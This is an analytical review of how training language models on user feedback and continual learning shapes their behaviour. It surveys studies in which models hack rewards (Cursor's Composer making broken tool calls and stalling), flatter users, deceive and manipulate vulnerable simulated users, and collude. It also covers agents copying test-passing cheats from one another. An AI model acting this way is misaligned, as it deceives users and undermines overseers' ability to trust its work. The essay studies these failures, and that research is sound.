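People disagree about whether OpenAI intended the sycophancy. Lambert reports that many respected people in AI thought the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. He considers it a training and evaluation error, and says that for the people who shape model behaviour at the leading laboratories, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". The New York Times found that OpenAI's product team paid close attention to retention. Both can be right, because a release decision that counts retention is enough to select for it, even if the people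 who trained the candidate models never considered it.

The remedy in OpenAI's first account carries some of the same risk. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would correct the error if people regret flattery after a month. But people who have come to depend on a chatbot may also say they are satisfied with it, and a long-term measure would reward that dependence more than a thumbs-up button can. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wanted the company to stop taking its training reward from users at all. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Shear argues that a model which games a mathematics test does little damage, while a model trained on user metrics will try to "hack our minds". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not promise in its second account to stop using thumbs-up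 and thumbs-down data as a reward.

### Whether the quick withdrawal is reassuring

The failure lasted about three and a half days by Lambert's count, which can be read as a sign that versioned training worked. Everyone received the new model at almost the same time, so users could compare it with the one they had used the day before, and thousands of complaints pointed to the same cause. The company could return to a saved version. It also had a strong commercial reason to act, because this kind of flattery made the product less useful, and Mowshowitz counts that as good news. Under continuous updating, the same change might have arrived too gradually for users to notice.

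The other reading is that people noticed so quickly only because the error was so crude. The best evidence for this is the version that OpenAI went back to, which staff called GG and the company had released in late March. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

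In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. HH was in use too briefly to account for most of them. The cases suggest that a milder form of the same behaviour could continue for months without a public reaction like the one that April weekend, but they don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

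The second reading seems more accurate about detection, and the first about repair. Separate versions made HH easy to remove once people had recognised the problem. But they didn't help OpenAI recognise it before release or lead it to remove GG, whose faults were less obvious and came with benefits OpenAI wanted to keep. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of OpenAI's next major model, accepts that forcing sycophancy to be more subtle is a large improvement in the short term, but expects that training against the visible kind will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways people don't notice.

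The commercial incentive that helped in April can also work against safety. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He said that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in the memo he linked to included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

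## What models learn when they are trained on live user feedback

OpenAI never published a test that separated the causes of the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Other developers and researchers have trained models on a reward from users and compared them with versions trained without it. The traits this training favours depend heavily on the exact reward signal, and range from flattery to much odder behaviour.

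### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and its model Composer writes and edits code for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer on its customers' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Composer therefore gets true online updates. Each cycle has five steps:

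1. The editor records how programmers respond to Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software turns the responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company deploys the new checkpoint.

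Cursor works this fast to keep the model it is training nearly the same as the model that produced the data. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error. The improvement looks real but modest, and the shorter wait could account for some of the drop in complaints. How often edits stay in the code is also an imperfect measure of their quality, since an edit can stay because nobody has looked at it closely.

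The training also produced two reward hacks. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid calls. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Discarded examples brought no positive reward either, so the habit probably grew because training made every scored failure less likely but didn't penalise broken calls. If broken calls started as 1 per cent of responses to hard tasks and each update doubled their odds against all other responses, they would make up more than half after seven updates, or about a day and a half at Cursor's pace. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

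In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose anything for code it didn't write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a bad choice. The editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention, but staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function.

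Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code are less forgiving, so each hack becomes "a bug report". This is plausible for hacks that get in a customer's way. But a falling statistic exposed the needless questions, and developers can watch statistics in a simulation too. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, a DevOps.com article, describes a later version that recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache and decompiled a program to reconstruct another. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools.

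The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, so that raising it would improve the model. But users have little reason to report a hack they enjoy. Programmers are also unusually good judges because they can run the code, though even they may not discover a security flaw within the hour or so that Composer usually waits for feedback.

### Gaming a measure and seeking influence

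A model games a measure when it raises a score without doing what the score is supposed to track. Composer did this with its broken tool calls, which didn't change the programmer's beliefs or wishes. Manipulating people is different because the model raises its score by changing what someone believes, feels or does in a way that harms them. For example, an assistant manipulates a customer if it gets a thumbs-up by telling them that a failed booking went through.

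Neither behaviour is necessarily influence-seeking. The lying assistant needs the customer's trust only until the customer clicks. One way to distinguish approval-seeking from influence-seeking is to check whether a model would accept a worse rating today in return for access to the customer's bank account next month. An influence-seeking model might, but a model that only pursues approval would not.

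Gaming a measure can be hard to distinguish from influencing people when people change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models each draft a routine email for 100 people. Both write a usable draft 90 per cent of the time, but one usually writes an excellent draft and the other a generic one. People who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, while people who get a generic one come back with another routine request. The better model succeeds on 70 per cent of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30 per cent.

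In the second round, the better model receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, so its success rate falls to 72 per cent. The weaker model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Over both rounds the weaker model leads by about 87 to 81 per cent, although it is no better at any task. A developer that chose by success rate in an A/B test would keep the weaker model, whose users had learned to expect little of it. Li's argument is theoretical, but few developers would think to check whether a model could be raising its score by steering people towards easy requests rather than by giving better answers.

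### Hearts, long conversations and thumbs

Meta tested a reward for user approval in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The hearts used for training came from earlier conversations, so this was versioned training with a user-feedback loop.

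| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so a 28 per cent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent.

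The clearest change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight also said goodbye unprompted, in one case turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model also marked down some proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

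Saying goodbye is an odd way for a system to gain influence over people, and Han and colleagues think it may reduce long-term engagement. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends and fictional characters, had pushed conversations toward more engagement by rewarding a different signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training reward models on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking or asked for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the reward model picked which one to send.

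In live tests, Chai's method made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised user retention by more than 30 per cent. It achieved this by choosing among the chatbot's replies, without changing the chatbot's weights.

The two experiments suggest that different measures of user approval can create different selection pressures. Using hearts as the reward favoured replies that ended the conversation, while using continued chatting favoured replies that prolonged it. Predicting how a feedback loop will change a model therefore requires knowing which button or statistic supplies the reward, and when people tend to press the button.

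Faster updates might correct some of these errors. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports training on a fixed set of real conversations, but predicts major gains from letting a deployed model learn continually from its users. Continual learning might have stopped Meta's model from repeating its goodbyes, because someone who has just received three in a row is unlikely to send a heart. It would not correct cheerful falsehoods that people like.

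*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on harm, from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It defines "disempowerment potential" as the potential for an AI to distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. A language model searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for these patterns. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and rarely made things up outright.

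The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was far below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Users apparently mark down harm only when they notice it, which is a serious limitation of thumbs ratings as a training signal.

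This evidence is observational. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Raw thumbs ratings also don't necessarily determine what a developer's training rewards. When the researchers used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the share of such replies changed little. That is better than raw user approval would suggest, but the preference model still offered little protection.

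### Manipulation of simulated users

Most of the direct evidence that training can produce manipulation comes from simulations, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot repeatedly on vulnerable people to see whether it learns to exploit them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations with the latest version and trained on those.

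Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user asked for a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded encouragement. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

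In the most important experiment, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful answers. If such an answer earns 1 point from these users and loses 1 point with everyone else, giving it to everyone earns an average of −0.96, so training should eliminate that behaviour. But a model that can tell the users apart can give harmful answers only to the 2 per cent and avoid the penalty from the others. The model learned to do roughly this, behaving well with nearly everyone and badly with the susceptible few. The users' background descriptions contained a hint about who was gullible, though the effect did not depend on that hint. A chatbot that remembers its users would have more clues than one reading a stranger's first message.

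Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, reduced the harm only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

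Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't establish how many real people reward harmful answers. The 2 per cent result makes this weakness less serious, because only a small minority would have to reward them. It also suggests that companies should worry less about paid raters than about users, since a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

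In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) applied similar training to persuasion. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the model trained on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives results for this variant. The win rate is against the same model before training, and the last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain false claims.

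| Task | Model | Win rate (%) | False claims before (%) | False claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. The audience saw only the competing messages, not the original product description or article, so it could not have penalised invented details.

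But some of these results fit poorly with the bargain in the paper's title, in which a model gains success by giving up honesty. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's false sales claims rose by about 40 per cent while its pitches became hardly any more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been partly a side effect of the training rather than something the audience selected for. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is by pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

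El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over from simulated customers to humans. El and Zou did not test whether people were responding to the false claims.

### Waiting for the outcome

In most of these experiments, the reward comes before anyone knows the outcome. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that such short-term ratings reinforce agreement and validation, and that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

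In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying ratings. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from simulated customers. Customers rated one version straight after the conversation, but rated the other only after learning whether the product met their needs. For example, a customer who wanted an 8K television might learn that the one they had bought was not 8K. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value to customers fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing.

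Liang and colleagues then tried both assistants on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can determine whether training favours honesty, at least where the outcome is easy to check. The people in the study learned the truth within minutes, while the client in Christiano's story discovers the fraud months later.

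Commercial systems already use a reward between these two. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on logs from real online shops, with a completed purchase as one reward. A purchase is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but it happens before the buyer has tried the product. Most of the buyers in Liang's first group, for example, completed a purchase they regretted.

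Developers find slow signals hard to use. Han and colleagues predicted heart reactions accurately but warn that retention is much harder to model. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between user messages. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. It would also be hard to tell which of the agent's many actions deserved credit, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes adding text feedback to help with this.

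Training systems to increase longer-term engagement may not remain difficult. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that rewards for later engagement improved retention-related measures in live tests at Pinterest. The system tested recommends posts and is not a language model. One of its rewards is for users taking up uses of the site beyond their established interests, so the system gets more reward when people change. Users may welcome the change, but the example shows how easily a longer horizon can make changing the user part of the goal.

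A longer delay therefore removes the reward for some deception, but it can also reward a model for making users depend on it. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight carries this risk. Liang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using a separate simulation to determine the outcome of each purchase, so the assistant can influence what the customer buys but not how well the product works. No such simulation exists for most of what people ask chatbots about.

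### Influence beyond one conversation

None of these studies shows a model seeking influence beyond a single conversation or task, and there seems to be no published experiment that trains a language model on user feedback and then tests for such behaviour. Chai's users came back for weeks, but its reward models scored individual replies, and a chatbot can keep people returning without having any tendency to pursue that result. The most sophisticated behaviour in Williams's experiments was singling out susceptible users, and it still served to raise the rating of the current conversation.

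The experiments were poorly suited to finding anything more because they mostly scored replies or conversations separately. As with Krueger's news recommender, training had no direct way to reinforce behaviour whose benefits come only later. Williams and colleagues did try rewarding sequences of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long sequences improve. Their result is weak evidence either way about whether rewarding longer sequences increases harm.

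The closest evidence is still Krueger's toy experiment, in which an outer loop of selection led simple learners to give up points now for more points later. A comparable chatbot test would need the same users to return over many conversations, and would check whether the model accepted lower ratings early on to gain trust or permissions that it used later. Krueger's context swapping could serve as a control. If the behaviour disappeared when a different copy of the model took over each user's next conversation, the later benefit had probably been driving it. With real people, the test would take months and raise the same ethical problems that led Williams and colleagues to use simulated users. Simulated users would need to change over time as real people do, and nobody yet knows how to model that well.

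## Which forms of continual learning exist or are planned

An agent can use a lesson later only if some part of the system stores it. Where the system stores it largely determines who else receives it and how fast it can spread. The table sorts the main forms of continual learning by where they store lessons, who shares the result and how often it changes.

| Storage | Who shares it | How often it changes | Can outcomes select traits? | How far traits spread |
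|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context (the text in front of the model) | One task, or a team that reads the same record | Every step | Yes, if the text shows what succeeded | To agents that read the same text, until someone clears it |
| One customer's text memory | One person or firm | After each task or conversation | Yes, if the agent saves or reuses what worked | To that customer's other agents |
| Shared text memory | Potentially all users | After each task | Yes, in the same way | To every agent that retrieves the note |
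| Small add-on weights | One session or one customer | From every few moments to every few weeks | Only if the update rule uses results | To nobody else, unless the developer copies or merges them |
| All weights | All users | Every few hours at the fastest | Yes, if users' reactions supply the reward | To everyone at the next update |

Context counts as continual learning only when it carries over from one job to the next. Agents can also save tools they have written, or change the order in which several models work on a job. These changes behave much like text memory, because people can read them and other agents can copy them.

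Whether outcomes can select for a trait depends more on what triggers a change than on how the change is stored. Titans, a design Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, the network adjusts its weights to store unexpected input, while older entries gradually fade. If an agent lied to a customer and closed a sale, the network might store the event, but the sale would not strengthen the habit of lying. Cursor's five-hour loop does select by outcome, because its reward comes from how programmers react.

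### What developers have built and announced

The largest developers' products mostly learn through text. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile that the model reads before each new one. Coding agents read files of standing instructions and saved skills, and summarise long sessions when the context window fills up. Knoche wrote in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that no frontier model could yet learn by changing its weights during use. Cursor comes closest to this, but no customer's copy of its model learns on its own.

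Hope, a later proposal from the Titans team, changes some parts of the network often and others slowly, so that new information can move gradually from the fast parts into the slow ones. Knoche reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as something the company could build into future Gemini models. The published experiments used small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion.

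DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, may be making continual learning more central to its research. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript, obtained by the newspaper National Business Daily, of an investor meeting in May 2026. In it, founder Liang Wenfeng calls continual learning a major unsolved research problem and a step towards artificial general intelligence. He also wants DeepSeek's models to help researchers develop later versions. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment told the newspaper that the meeting took place and that the contents were credible. Software produced the transcript from a recording, and according to a warning in the English version, it does not identify the speakers and may contain wrong names and numbers. Even if the transcript is accurate,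 it is evidence of the company's priorities rather than of a working method.

Oak Lab rejects the separation between training and use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the company with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning" because, he says, all learning is continual. The founders want agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. They argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Such an agent would have no final checkpoint for a developer to test before release.

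*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes offering continual learning as a service to firms that already run agents, so that those agents can learn online from their accumulated experience.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle to updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding to 1989 work by McCloskey and Cohen. Training on a new task changes the weights the network used for the old one, and nothing in the new data reverses the change.

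A model with a single weight w is enough to show the problem. Suppose its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1, with no error. Training on B then moves w to 3, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4. There are three common ways to limit the damage:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training. With equal shares of A and B, w settles at 2 and the error is 1 on each task.
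- A larger model may have enough spare weights to learn B without disturbing A.
- Add-on weights leave the old ones alone. The developer freezes w at 1 and trains an extra weight v, which reaches 2. The model uses w for task A and w + v for task B, and makes no error on either.

The last method works only if the system can tell which task it faces. Chan thinks these methods have made forgetting less of a problem, but points out that add-on weights usually handle one round of learning rather than a long series. After enough training, networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Sutton is more optimistic and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm he and his colleagues developed.

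Some evidence suggests that a design like Hope can reduce forgetting. Its creators built part of it into an existing Llama model and had the model learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model that learned both from its context largely lost the first language after it was given the second. The version with three levels of changing weights did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

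Forgetting is more worrying when the lost ability is caution. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had trained itself to use a computer by practising tasks it had failed. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites. Models that trained for 200 steps by writing and solving their own coding problems also gradually became less safe. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training.

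Storing what an agent learns as text avoids overwriting its weights, but old memories can still interfere with new tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents twelve rounds of code repairs and let them save skills. The same skill could improve or reduce overall performance depending only on how widely the agents retrieved it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed an agent that stored its knowledge in a folder of notes and scripts. When it moved to a new stage, it kept the rules it had learned but discarded the scripts it had used to establish them. Old notes sometimes made it perform worse. An agent that keeps a rule without the evidence for it is less likely to notice when the rule no longer applies.

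### How much agents gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much current agents improve as they work. It covers software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

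A capable model can score well without learning anything. To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it added 15 of the 60 points it could have added. The best system tested had a gain of about that size.

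| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
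| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 gained just as much with GPT-5.4. Agents often held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback, or drew general rules from coincidences. A stronger model did not always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent from its full history, less than the smaller Sonnet. The tests used tens of problems per task rather than months of work, and included no method that updates weights. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how well they perform today.

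*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) argues that many benchmarks use the wrong sequences of tasks. If nothing in the first task helps with the second, the benchmark can't measure the value of a good memory. The paper introduces sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful later. These sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than ordinary sequences did. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

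Memory looks more useful in simulated office work. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays, and every memory system beat having no memory. But adding a specialised system to an agent's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *SCLATE* and *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that keeping some record of past work reliably helps, but more elaborate ways of managing it often don't.

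### Behaviour that drifts while the weights stay fixed

Memory that helps an agent work better can also make it behave worse. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model solve programming tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it found. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of attempts that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but much smaller drop in refusals in web agents.

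Another of their experiments comes closer to outcome-based selection. They gave seven leading models short histories of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action had received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before, although it now harmed the user or the firm. In one case the agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the models chose the harmful action without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows how easily past success can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in practice.

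They also let a customer service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was good until round 60, then suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The user's approval selected for a habit without changing any of the model's weights. The result comes from ten test questions in one scenario, but the mechanism is simple and could easily occur in a real call centre.

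Selection can also act on how an agent organises its work. Shao and colleagues used a program that generated variations of a coding workflow, tested them and built on the best. After 20 rounds, the share of harmful requests the agent refused had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow produced three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous, although the workflow itself looked harmless. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, though the scores came from coding tests rather than users.

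Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied drift that comes from an agent's recent successes in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They trained a small Qwen model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. The model lost 0.7 points per problem for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly, while a correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The model then solved a growing number of easy problems, with the results kept in its context, before facing hard ones. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent.

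The drift left the model worse off under the experiment's own scoring rules, although Han's team describes this kind of drift as self-interested. Using the tool less gained the model about 0.2 points per hard problem, but the extra mistakes lost it 0.7. It seems to have learned a sensible habit on easy problems and wrongly applied it to hard ones. That is a real risk for an agent that learns from routine work, but it isn't evidence of selection for whatever scores best.

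In the other main experiment, eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent, and if too few did, it shrank by 20 per cent. Everyone else's stayed the same, so an agent could expect to gain from colluding only if it thought success more likely than not. All the agents saw one another's choices and results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. In one group with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents and collusion often fell almost to zero. The conditions of the game therefore mattered as much as the training.

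### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of this kind of spread. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, all running released models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer.

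Vaid found that only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work, and even a single accepted cheat had a large effect.

The labels help to separate selection from plain imitation. Success clearly made the cheat spread further, but many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat rejected or penalised. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 per cent still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Much of the effect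 came simply from seeing a method that worked on an otherwise impossible test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The experiment used two problems. Across both, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. On the other, cheating reached 30 per cent after three more rounds without warnings from honest agents, and 12 per cent with them. In the smaller teams, a warning worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

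When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Text memory can pass on a bad habit, but these brief notes passed on very little of it.

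The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents in the study ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which developer's models cheat less may depend on the set-up. Still, the result for Opus 5.5 shows that fixed weights can give a model a disposition strong enough to resist this kind of social pressure.

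### Whether memory and retraining will be enough

Some researchers expect developers to manage with text memory and regular new versions. Knoche argues for this by comparing it to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Some models can already take in more than a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long books. Developers also train agents to split off a subtask and keep only a summary of the result. One such method cut the text the agent had to hold by about 90 per cent. A new version every few months can add whatever doesn't fit into notes.

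This approach is also cheaper. A developer saves money by processing many users' requests together, and loses much of that saving if each user has different weights. At one byte per weight, storing a separate copy of a trillion-weight model takes about a terabyte, so copies for a thousand customers would take a thousand terabytes. Add-ons a thousandth of that size would take one terabyte in total, which is a good reason to expect them before fully personal models. Knoche expects the earliest uses to be updates that a developer computes in advance and shares among many users. A large firm might also pay for its own model, trained on its code and documents, if the model did the work of engineers who cost over $200,000 a year.

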